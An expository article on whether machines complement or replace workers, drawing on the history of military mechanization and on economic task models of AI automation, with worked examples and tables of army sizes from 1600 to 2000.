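# When automation complements people and when it replaces them: the evidence from military mechanization

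## What it means for a machine to complement or replace a person

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. Economists say a machine complements people when having more of it raises the number of people an employer wants or the value of their work, and replaces them when having more of it lowers the number needed for the same output. Artificial intelligence has revived an old argument about which effect is stronger, and military history provides one of the longest records of evidence. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, armies have bought railways, machine guns, tanks, missiles and drones. Historians use the term mechanization for this substitution of vehicles, weapons and other equipment for the muscle, movement and fire of soldiers and animals. Over the same period, the armies of the great powers first grew enormously and later shrank, so the record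 appears to contain both effects.

### Tasks and jobs

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once. The International Labour Organization defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs for an employer or in self-employment. A task is one piece of that work, and a person, a machine or both together can do it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to patients, coordinates with other doctors and manages staff. Similarly, a rifleman marches, carries loads, digs, keeps watch, shoots, and holds ground by staying on it. A truck takes over the marching and much of the carrying, but he still does the rest.

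A machine's advantage over a person at one task is therefore weak evidence of what will happen to the person's job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) distinguishes four stages: exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and a change in employment. A machine may be able to do some of an army's tasks (exposure) for decades before the army adopts it, and the army may adopt it without discharging anyone. The machine's productivity alone is not enough to determine its net effect on jobs and wages.

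The definition of replacement includes the words "for the same output" because a machine that reduces the labour needed for each unit can still raise total employment if output grows enough. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) quotes a writer of 1918 who credited the steam engine with making it as easy to move and feed a hundred men as it had been to move and feed one a century before. Locomotives greatly reduced the number of horses and wagon drivers needed to supply each soldier, and governments used the saving to field more soldiers. In general, if a machine halves the labour in each unit and output triples, the employer needs 50 percent more people. Economists' models of automation are largely about when output grows enough to raise total employment.

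### Headcount, pay and share

People may use any of three tests to judge whether a machine has been good or bad for workers: whether the employer wants more people (the headcount test), whether each person earns more (the pay test), and whether the labour share rises (the share test). The labour share is the portion of total income or cost that goes to people for their work. A workshop that spends 60 on wages and 40 on machines has a labour share of 60 per cent.

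The tests often disagree, most plainly in the case of a conscript army. Suppose a state conscripts 100,000 men, pays each of them one crown a day, and spends the same total on guns, horses and wagons. Railways then make it possible to supply 500,000 men, so the state expands its army to that size at the same daily pay and buys the trains, guns and shells the larger army needs.

| | Before the railway | After the railway |
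|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Daily pay of each | 1 crown | 1 crown |
| Daily cost of soldiers | 100,000 crowns | 500,000 crowns |
| Daily cost of equipment | 100,000 crowns | 1,500,000 crowns |
| Labour share of cost | 50% | 25% |

The railway is a powerful complement to soldiers when measured by headcount, but it has not raised their pay, and their share has fallen by half. All three results are correct, and two people could argue indefinitely about whether the railway "helped" soldiers if they were using different measures.

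Real conscript pay was about as detached from demand as pay in the invented example. In May 1939, less than four months before the Second World War, a minister told the British Parliament that foreign conscripts' daily pay, in English money, was about 1¼ pence in France, 2¾ pence in Russia and 10½ pence in Germany (Hansard, 1939). Official exchange rates distort the comparison, but probably not by enough to explain an eightfold gap between France and Germany, neighbours that were arming against each other with broadly similar weapons. Governments set conscripts' pay, and a French private could not get more by threatening to leave.

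Even where workers can leave, the tests still give different results. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), studied two American clerical jobs in which computers took over routine tasks between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software removed the filing and simple arithmetic but left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did could earn more. In the stockroom, software removed the tracking and pricing calculations that had once needed training, leaving counting and shelving, which many more people could do.

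Across 303 occupations, they found the same pattern of rising pay and falling employment where jobs came to require more expertise. They allow that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because cheap bookkeeping met all the demand for it. Under either explanation, employment and pay moved in opposite directions. Multiplying the two gives a rough wage bill, if hours did not change much, and this reverses the ranking again. The accounting clerks' combined earnings fell by about 5 per cent, while those of the inventory clerks, each of whom earned less, more than doubled.

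Pay and share can part company across a whole economy, because the average hourly wage is the product of two things:

*w = λ × (Y / L)*

Here *w* is the average wage, *λ* the labour share, *Y* total output and *L* the hours that people work. Suppose the labour share drops from 0.60 to 0.50 while machines lift output per hour from $50 to $70. The wage then rises from $30 to $35, even though workers receive a smaller share of output. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that something like this happened in the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. They estimate that the decline in the share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes competitive markets, in which the share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls because dominant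 firms keep more of their revenue, they expect wages to fall too. The average wage also doesn't show which workers gained.

None of the three tests measures bargaining power, which is what a group can obtain because others would lose if it refused to work, fight, pay or obey. A single French conscript had almost none, since the state could imprison him for refusing, but the state could not do without conscripts as a group. Onorato and colleagues note that governments have often granted new rights to the people they mobilized, and that a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage during the First World War. Pay data do not capture gains like the vote. If soldiers did win the vote because the state needed them, then people replaced by machines may lose bargaining power as well as wages.

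### A short chronology of military mechanization

Each of the main military machines took over a different part of the soldier's work.

- Railway and telegraph, from the 1850s: trains carried men, food and munitions, and the telegraph let commanders direct forces too large and scattered for messengers. France made the first major military use of railways in Italy in 1859, though Morrison, in *Military Movements*, finds that animals still did most of the hauling outside Europe up to 1918, with exceptions such as the American Civil War.
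- Machine gun, from the 1880s: a few men with one weapon could produce the fire of a large body of riflemen. By the First World War it had made open ground so deadly that infantry dug in.
- Motor vehicle and tank, from the First World War: trucks carried supplies on from the point where the rails stopped. Engineers designed the tank to cross the ground that machine guns had closed.
- Precision weapons, from the late 1960s: laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles could hit a target without an army anywhere near it. Soviet planners came to fear that American progress in such weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.
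- Drones, in wide use from the 2000s: aircraft, and later boats and ground vehicles, went where a crew would otherwise have had to go. People at a distance steered most of them.

A mass army consists of up to a tenth of the population, usually conscripts. Onorato and colleagues argue that transport technology first made such armies possible and that precision weapons then made them less worthwhile.

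The entry for drones covers both remotely operated machines, which a person steers from a distance, and autonomous ones, which select their own actions for at least part of a mission. The line between them is blurry in practice. In *Comment on Scharre*, the Duke University economist Gross cites Ukrainian work on drones that can finish the last stretch of an attack themselves if the pilot loses contact. Gross traces autonomy in weapons back to the automatic machine gun and sorts the military uses of AI by their effect on people. Software that handles routine work, such as identifying targets, complements skilled staff, who can then attend to the cases that need judgement. Software that coordinates huge numbers of cheap, expendable machines substitutes for people. "Complement" here refers to the value of the skilled person's remaining work, which can rise while the number of posts falls, as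 the accounting clerks found.

### What armies can teach about firms

Armies make a good test partly because states have counted soldiers for so long. Onorato and colleagues assembled figures on army size and recruitment for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, whereas the clerks' history covers four decades. The old figures are rough because governments had reason to exaggerate the size of their armies, and where possible the researchers used counts of men actually serving rather than counts on paper.

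Armies are also under heavy pressure to adopt weapons that work, because ignoring a good one may lead to defeat, but Gross gives reasons to think this pressure matters less in peacetime. Large military organizations have routines, rival branches and old equipment to protect, and the United States, as the dominant power for decades, had less reason than most to change its methods radically. Some of its attempts to do so, including the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, failed because they were too complex. Gross suspects that sweeping change may have to wait for a crisis. A long delay between an invention and a fall in the number of soldiers may therefore be due more to organizational habits than to limits in the technology.

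A third advantage is that a defence ministry pays for soldiers and machines out of one budget, so the trade-off between them appears in a single set of accounts. In civilian life, one firm may own the machine while the job is lost at another.

Armies differ greatly from firms, however, because an enemy adapts to the machines used against it. An enemy who faces guided missiles will hide, disperse, jam their signals or shoot them down. Gross lists such countermeasures, along with security holes and the need for electrical power, among the weaknesses that AI brings to weapons. Soldiers may therefore have to resume a task that a machine seemed to have taken over for good, which seldom happens to handloom weavers.

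Military output also counts only relative to the enemy's. If every mill doubles the cloth that each worker makes, customers eventually have enough cloth, but if two opposing armies both double the firepower of each soldier, neither is nearer to winning. Both then have a reason to use the labour they save for still more firepower instead of sending men home. The military record may therefore understate how many jobs labour-saving machines would cut in a business with limited demand. Some civilian work is similar to war in this respect. Two law firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit, for example, may well respond to a labour-saving tool by writing longer briefs.

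Onorato and colleagues cite an argument dating back to the philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick in 1883. Paying a very large army the market wage, it holds, would take taxes heavy enough to damage the economy, so the state conscripts soldiers instead, which amounts to a tax in kind. TIME's *Scanty Pay*, a report from the years after the First World War, gave a French private's new pay as about 4 cents a day, while American privates, who were volunteers, started at 70 cents. The franc was weak and Americans were richer, but in the same report American lieutenants earned only about six times what French ones did, so conscription probably explains part of the difference between the privates.

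Conscription also distorts the split between labour and equipment in a single budget. In an example from Econlib, an online economics library, the army would need to offer $20,000 a year to attract enough volunteers but drafts men at $12,000, so each draftee pays a hidden tax of $8,000. Extending the example to 100,000 draftees and $1.2 billion of equipment gives a recorded labour share of 50 per cent, but a true share of 62.5 per cent once the hidden tax is counted. If the state then abolishes the draft and pays the full $20,000, the recorded share rises by 12.5 points although the equipment has not changed. Any comparison of military budgets before and after the end of a draft has this problem.

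Finally, victory has no market price. An economist can value a carmaker's output by what buyers pay for the cars and divide by the hours worked to measure productivity. In the wage formula above, an army has an *L* and a *w* but no usable *Y*, so its labour share can only be a share of cost. Historians have to judge how much soldiers and machines contribute from battles, which also depend on the opponent, and from budgets, in which a tank that costs twice as much as its predecessor raises the machines' share of cost whether or not it fights any better.

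## What task models predict about complementing and replacing

Economists use task models to predict when a machine will raise or lower the demand for people. These models represent production as a list of tasks and predict whether a person or a machine will do each one. The best-known version, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2015), describes an economy in which firms automate old tasks while new, more complex versions of existing tasks appear. People tend to have the advantage in the new versions.

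### Who does each task

In the model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 6 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs $5. A machine that rents for $40 an hour and processes 10 invoices does them for $4 each, so the firm switches. If clerks worked for $20 an hour, each invoice would cost $3.33 by hand and the clerk would keep the task, even though the machine would still be faster. The choice therefore depends on the wage as well as the technology. High wages give firms more reason to automate, and a state that pays its conscripts a few pence a day may see little reason to buy machines that would spare them.

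A machine that is better than people at everything won't necessarily do everything. Gans (2025), in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, explains this using opportunity cost, the value of what the machine or person could otherwise be doing. If a machine can earn $100 an hour designing bridges and $15 an hour sorting mail, its owner will leave the mail to people as long as there are too few machines to design all the bridges. This protection depends on machines being scarce.

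Suppose an economy makes one product from ten tasks and spends a tenth of its income on each. People do eight of the tasks and machines do two, so workers as a group receive 80 per cent of income, the labour share. When machines take over one more task, the labour share drops to 70 per cent. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the displacement effect. They show that automation always lowers the labour share and may lower the demand for labour even while it raises productivity.

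Workers still gain if output grows enough. Total pay is the labour share times output, so in this example output has to grow by more than a seventh to make up for the lost task. That growth comes from the machine's cost saving, which may be very small. If a machine does the task for 5 per cent less than a person, it cuts total costs by only half a per cent, because the task accounts for a tenth of them. A slightly cheaper machine is therefore a greater threat to workers as a group than a vastly cheaper one. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the same case about AI, arguing that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation benefit workers, provided that the machines are far better than the people.

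New tasks have the opposite effect. If someone in the ten-task economy invents an eleventh task that only people can do, and spending again divides evenly, people now do eight tasks out of eleven and the labour share recovers from 70 to about 73 per cent. The army truck, for instance, replaced the infantryman's march but created work for drivers and mechanics. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect and show that it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour. In 2019 they attributed the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred these changes from industry-level data and did not observe which tasks moved between people and machines, so anything else that changed an industry's labour share could distort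 the result.

A falling labour share can keep raising wages for some time, as the American figures in the previous section showed. Autor and Kausik prove that there is a labour share at which wages are highest, and that it depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While the actual share is above that level, automation raises output by a larger proportion than it reduces the workers' share, so wages rise. Further automation lowers wages once the share is below that level. In some economies the wage-maximizing share may lie at one of the extremes, so a government can't tell from the theorem alone how far automation can go before wages start to fall.

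### How much more people buy

The effect on headcount depends heavily on demand. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If automation lets each worker make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. If a lower price brings in enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers instead.

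Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. When output per worker doubles, the price halves if wages are the only cost and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales are then multiplied by 2^*e* and the number of workers by half that factor. In the last column of the table, wages make up only half of the cost and the other half does not change, so the price falls by a quarter.

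| Elasticity of demand | Units sold (100 before) | Workers (100 before) | Workers if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 77 |

A demand elasticity above 1 is enough to add jobs only when the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per unit. If automation halves that labour and wages are half the cost, the elasticity must be about 2.4 just to keep everyone employed. If a firm without competitors keeps its price the same, half its workers lose their jobs, whatever the elasticity.

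Elasticity may also change as a market fills. Cheap bookkeeping may at first attract thousands of small shops that had never kept proper accounts, but once every shop keeps them, a further fall in price brings in few new customers. Similar improvements would then add clerks at first and remove them later. Governments likewise decide how much more force to field when force becomes cheaper, and between rival armies that response is likely to be large, as the previous section explained. Armies could therefore grow and then shrink even if every new machine saved labour.

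The elasticity of substitution between machines and people is the percentage rise in the ratio of machines to people when the relative price of machines falls by one per cent. If that price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, the employer uses 41 per cent more machines per person, but spending on machines falls by 29 per cent relative to spending on people. With an elasticity of 1.5, the employer uses 183 per cent more machines per person, and relative spending on them rises by 41 per cent. Cheaper machines thus raise the labour share of cost when this elasticity is below 1 and lower it when the elasticity is above 1.

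### Jobs in which every task must go right

The invoice clerk's machine could take over one task without affecting how well the clerk did the others. In many jobs, though, doing one task badly takes away most of the value of the rest. A patrol that marches and shoots well but falls asleep on watch is worth very little, and so is a skillful operation on the wrong knee. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named this kind of production after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time.

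In the model Imas sets out, a job consists of *n* tasks, and output is the quality of every task multiplied together. The worker has *h* hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the same for all tasks. The employer can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality *θ*, which leaves the worker all *h* hours for the remaining tasks.

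Suppose there are ten tasks and *a* × *h* is 10, so that the worker's quality on each task is ten times the share of the day spent on it. The worker does best by dividing the day evenly. By hand, each task gets a tenth of the day and reaches quality 1, and output is 1 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 1. If machines do *k* of the tasks, output is

*θ^k × (10 / (10 − k))^(10 − k)*

With machines of quality 1, exactly as good as the worker was at the start, the formula gives the following results.

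| Tasks done by machines | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 37 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | – | 1 |

Output rises to 39 even though the machines do their six tasks no better than the worker did, because the worker concentrates on the other four and does each two and a half times as well. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It makes the machine a complement to the person who keeps the remaining tasks, so they conclude that labour income can rise while machines take over part of a job.

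The table also shows that the employer stops at six machines, because a seventh would do a task at quality 1 that the worker could do at 2.5, and output would fall. As machines improve, the employer automates the worker's remaining tasks one at a time, the seventh once machine quality passes about 1.06, the eighth at about 1.5 and the ninth at 2.5. The worker then does the one remaining task at quality 10, so automating it raises output only after machine quality has risen another fourfold, to above 10. The first machine is worth having at a quality of only 0.39, because the time it frees makes up for its poor work.

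The published model assumes the multiplication, the fixed day, the equal tasks and the constant quality of machines. It also assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which has a large effect on the results. A lawyer who spends ten times as long on a contract probably won't make it ten times better. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output with six machines would be 6.25 instead of 39, and a machine would do the last task better than the worker once its quality passed 3.2. The worker would still gain from concentrating, but by much less and for a shorter time.

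The example also leaves out wages and the rent of machines. Dismissing the worker saves a wage, so an employer may accept a worse result. At a machine quality of 8, replacing the person on the last task cuts output by a fifth, but the employer still gains if the wage was more than the lost output plus the rent of the extra machine. Imas argues from this incentive that the number of tasks in a job matters a great deal. A firm that spends $10 million automating one task in a job of twenty still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, while a firm that spends it on the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore thinks that long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are at greater risk of replacement than management consultants, whose work has seven or eight connected parts.

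Indices of exposure to AI generally add up the tasks that a machine could do. Gans and Goldfarb expect such indices to overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. The indices could also understate displacement for a job with one large task that machines are only beginning to do.

The model also does not determine who gets the extra output. A worker who produces 39 times as much may earn more, but only if the remaining tasks need a skill that other people lack. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans therefore asks what expertise a job still requires after automation and whether the worker can use the freed time well. In the stockrooms described in the previous section, the remaining tasks were counting and shelving, and pay fell.

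### Why adoption can come in jumps

Gans and Goldfarb's model also implies that employers may adopt machines in bundles. In the earlier ten-task job, if each machine has quality 1 and rents for 5 units of output, one machine raises output from 1 to 2.6, so the employer is worse off than with handwork. Two or three machines also leave the employer worse off. With four machines, output is 21.4 for a rent of 20, which is slightly better than handwork. With six, output is 39 for a rent of 30, which is the best choice. An employer who tried one machine at a time would give up after the first. If the rent fell gradually from 7 to 6, the best number of machines would jump from zero to six when the rent reached about 6.3.

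Jumps may also arise from the order in which people do their work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps. When AI does one step alone, a person has to check the result, but when AI does several neighbouring steps in a chain, the person checks only the end of the chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps while the person reads only the finished draft.

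A firm may give AI a task that a person does better if AI also does the steps before and after it, because a person then checks only the final result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI succeeds at finding the data 95 per cent of the time, at the analysis 70 per cent and at drafting 95 per cent. Each check takes a person 50 minutes, and a failure means another attempt and another check. Doing the analysis by hand takes 40 minutes, while checking AI's analysis until it is right takes about 71 minutes on average. But a person who does the analysis must also check the data and the draft separately, which brings the total to about 145 minutes. If AI does all three steps, it succeeds 63 per cent of the time and checking the final result takes about 79 minutes on average, including repeat checks, so the firm gives all three steps to AI.

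With the same numbers, improvements in AI's success rate on the analysis change nothing while the rate is below about 38 per cent, because the person still does that step by hand. Above that threshold, the person's analysis work disappears all at once, and every further improvement saves time. Demirer and colleagues compare this to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little gain for years before firms reorganize around it.

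They also looked for chains in actual use. They combined people's ratings of whether AI could do many occupational tasks with data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on whether people were using AI for those tasks. Steps done by AI came in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring steps, even when comparing similar steps. Workflows whose AI-suited steps lay far apart used AI less than others with the same share of such steps. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order, but the results also held for a set of business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The findings fit the theory but don't prove that the effort of checking AI's work is the cause, because neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

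Firms may also change which tasks make up a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation tends to split a job in two when the machine has standardised interfaces that anyone can operate, and to widen the job when the machine needs its operator's knowledge of the particular case. A rule that protects the bundle of tasks in a senior post can preserve that post while eliminating the junior role that used to do the automated task. Counting workers in only one occupation may therefore miss much of automation's effect.

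At the level of whole firms, losses may be gradual or sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a simple economy of coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which lies close to the weaker of the two. Either specialist alone scores 1.8, but a balanced team scores 5. Coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when writers join them, although their coding is no better. An AI that scored 4 on both skills would be more competent than any person in this economy but less competent than the balanced team.

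In Imas and colleagues' model, coordination limits the size of human firms. The best firm size is *1.75 / (1 − c) − 1*, where *c* measures how well members build on each other's work. The best size is 6 at a *c* of 0.75 and 34 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as *c* approaches 1. If AI agents passed that point, a giant firm made up mostly of AI could undersell the human firms, and employment would fall suddenly. Employment falls gradually while AI displaces workers inside mixed firms. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts. They cite tests in which groups of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because the agents lost context when they handed work to each other.

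### When no bottleneck is left

A bottleneck task is one that machines cannot yet do well and without which the rest of the output is worth little. In the O-ring example, the worker's last task was a bottleneck until machine quality passed 10. The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two situations with a pair of formulas. While people hold a bottleneck, output depends on computing power multiplied by labour:

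*Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α*

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *L* the amount of labour and *α* the share of tasks that still need people. The wage is *αY / L*, so if output doubles and the workforce and the share stay the same, the wage doubles too. After machines can do everything, the two are added together:

*Y = A × (Q + κL)*

The wage is now *Aκ*, a constant, where *κ* is the computing power needed to do one person's work and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Adding computing power can raise output a thousandfold without changing the wage.

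Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the second formula from two premises: that some finite, though possibly very large, amount of computing can do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work grows too or its price rises without limit, and lists energy, logistics and national security as likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, which may be true of crafts, hospitality and customer support. Under the two premises, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People do not keep any of it through comparative advantage, because the supply of human labor is fixed. If only people did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, until firms found it worthwhile to use even a very large amount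 of computing power to produce more of it.

The cost of computing therefore caps wages. If $25 of computing power can do an hour of an accountant's most demanding work, no firm will pay an accountant much more than $25 an hour. The cap still applies if the accountant moves to supplementary work that has not been automated, because a higher wage would give firms a reason to automate that work too. Labour's share of income then shrinks as computing power grows, even though each person's wage stays the same. Suppose all human work in an economy is worth 100 units of computing power. If machines add another 100 units, people receive half of all income. If machines add 900, people receive a tenth, and if they add 9,900, a hundredth.

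By the estimates that Restrepo cites, human work would take a long time to become a negligible part of the total if doing a person's work needed as much computing as a brain performs. A brain may carry out 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate puts all the world's computers at about 10^21, which would make them equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. However, an AI model may need much less computing than a brain performs to draft a contract, and the long-run limit that Restrepo quotes, 10^54, is so large that human work would be negligible beside it.

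In Restrepo's model, AI doesn't make workers poorer as a group, which may be the paper's most surprising result. Some workers could always move to an imaginary zone without AI and produce what they had produced before. In a competitive market, their pay outside the zone can't be lower than what they would make inside it, so total wages must be at least as high as they were before AI. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland or electricity, it has to outbid data centres for them, and wages can fall. Individual workers can also lose even when total wages don't fall. If better software sets the pace of automation, a person's wage loses its scarcity premium as soon as the last task in their skill is automated, and it drops to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the supply of computing power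 sets the pace, the wage loses that premium gradually.

### Whether full automation is the end point

The main argument against full automation is that a few tasks may resist it, and a few are enough to limit growth. Autor reports a calculation by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which tasks substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up a share *s* of the economy, output would grow by a factor of *1 / (1 − s)*. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2 per cent. Infinite productivity in half of the economy would double output. In their scenario where some tasks permanently need people, growth slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve, and the labour share rises towards 100 per cent. With full automation,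 growth explodes and the labour share becomes small.

Gans and Goldfarb's paper shows how much a person's remaining tasks are worth as long as machines can't do them. A high value is also an incentive to build a machine that can. The paper therefore doesn't establish that the labour share is unlikely to collapse, although *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took it as a further sign of this.

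Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this incentive in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, work generates data that trains machines to do the work. If tasks depend heavily on each other, the economy must produce plenty of whatever only people can do, so it also accumulates the data needed to automate those tasks. This complementarity protects workers in the short run but leads to full automation in the long run, and wages eventually stop rising. If tasks substitute easily for each other, capital may concentrate in a few data-rich tasks, leaving automation partial and wages growing. If data from one task also helps machines do others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows in either case.

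They find that the process is slow, though, if the stock of capital stays fixed, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share were proportional to one over the square root of the years elapsed, it would halve between year 10 and year 40, and again by year 160. Many people would still be doing tasks that machines could do, because computing power was more useful elsewhere.

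Some work may need people because customers want a person. Restrepo argues that a sufficiently powerful AI therapist, available at any hour and familiar with everything about the patient, would win over most people who now insist on a human one. This seems plausible for diagnosis and less so for a judge or a priest, where part of what people value is that a person takes responsibility. Such jobs could survive as supplementary work, but in Restrepo's model their wages would not rise. Gans objects that the basic task model leaves out what AI can actually do, and much of the disagreement over the end point does depend on that. On balance, the argument from bottlenecks is a stronger reason to expect a long transition than to think that full automation will never come.

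### Conditions to look for in the evidence

Whichever end point is right, the models agree fairly well about what decides between complementing and replacing along the way:

- Cheaper output adds jobs if buyers or governments want so much more of it that the growth outweighs the labour saved on each unit.
- People remain valuable while they hold at least one task that the rest depends on, and more so if the time that machines free makes them better at it.
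- A machine far cheaper than the person it displaces enlarges output and may raise wages elsewhere, while a slightly cheaper one mostly just takes the task.
- The labour share holds up only if new tasks for people appear about as quickly as machines take over old ones.
- Jobs with few tasks, and jobs whose automatable tasks lie next to each other, tend to go abruptly.
- Pay rises with demand if the remaining task needs a skill that few people have and if they are free to refuse the work.
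- Once a machine can do the last task, the cost of running it puts a ceiling on the wage.

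## Army size and military spending over four centuries

Task models don't determine how much more output a buyer wants when it becomes cheaper. For armies, researchers have studied this using counts of soldiers, which go back to about 1600 for the great powers, and military budgets, which are usable from the early nineteenth century. Armies grew enormously once railways could feed them and shrank again in the age of guided missiles, although the evidence that missiles caused the decline is much weaker than the evidence that railways caused the growth. Economists who study the budgets disagree about how easily equipment replaces soldiers, and their estimates differ enough to give opposite predictions for future demand for soldiers.

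### What the railway changed

Before the railway, food limited the size of an army. Soldiers could walk to war, but someone had to carry their bread and ammunition and the fodder for their horses. Armies therefore lived mostly off the land, and a large one soon used up a district's food. Napoleon's armies were famous for their speed, and Onorato and colleagues point out that they had to keep moving to avoid starving.

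Wagons from the rear were of little help over long distances, because the horses ate much of what they hauled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wagon carries 1,000 kg, its four horses eat 40 kg a day in total, and a soldier eats 1 kg a day. If the army is five days from its depot, the horses eat 400 kg on the round trip and the wagon delivers 600 kg every ten days, enough for 60 soldiers. At ten days' distance it delivers only 200 kg every twenty days, enough for 10 soldiers. To carry food alone, an army of a million would need about 17,000 wagons at five days' distance and 100,000 wagons with 400,000 horses at ten. At twelve and a half days the horses eat the whole load. Four trains a day, each carrying 300 tonnes, would feed a million soldiers at any of these distances.

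Supply was thus a bottleneck, because a general gained nothing from an extra soldier the wagons could not feed. Once locomotives did the hauling, governments had a use for far more soldiers.

Precision weapons took over a different task, delivering explosives to a target. That task had been much of the reason for gathering so many people in one place. Onorato and colleagues quote Major Leonard Litton, an American air force officer, who wrote in 2000 that forces no longer had to be in the same area to strike the same target, and that gathering them in one place might be dangerous.

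### Counts of soldiers from 1600 to 2000

Onorato and colleagues tested this account on 443 cases, covering every year in which one of their thirteen great powers was at war and they could find a count of its army. They counted troops under the national government's command for use against foreign enemies and left out reserves, colonial troops and police. They used only war years partly because peacetime counts are scarce before 1815.

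| Century | Cases | Average army | Largest army | Average mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 69 | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 152 | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 80 | 482,000 | 2.0 million | 1.7% |
| 20th | 142 | 2.8 million | 12.5 million | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but the mobilization rate, the armed forces divided by the population, barely changed for three centuries before doubling after 1900. Nineteen of the twenty highest rates in the data come from the twentieth century. The exception is Sweden in 1632, at 19 per cent, but that figure is misleading because foreigners made up much of the Swedish army.

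The researchers then compared each country's wartime armies with its own armies at other times and estimated how far the average shifted after 1789 (the French Revolution), 1859 (the first major military use of railways), and 1970 (the arrival of effective cruise missiles).

| Shift after | Army size | Mobilization rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.3 (indistinguishable from zero) |
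| 1859 | +2,031,000 | +2.1 |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 | −2.0 |

After 1970, the great powers mobilized about the same fraction of their people as before 1859, but their armies were some 865,000 larger on average because their populations had grown.

The 1789 result matters because the main rival explanation for mass armies is political. Many historians and political scientists credit the French revolutionaries, who declared in 1793 that the whole nation could be obliged to fight. The French army's peak size doubled, from 364,000 soldiers in 1747 to 732,000 in 1794, but part of the increase came from a larger population. The share of the population in the army rose by only about 60 per cent, to 2.7 per cent, and within three years it had fallen back to 1.4 per cent, an ordinary rate for the eighteenth century. Napoleon's army peaked in 1812 at 800,000 men, again 2.7 per cent of the population.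 In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as in 1812 and took in more than 15 per cent of the population.

Nationalism may still have increased army size where railway networks were large. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that schools teach national loyalty. Literacy alone was not associated with larger armies, but among countries with large railway networks, the more literate ones fielded more soldiers. Apparently, willing recruits did little to enlarge an army unless the state had the railways to feed them.

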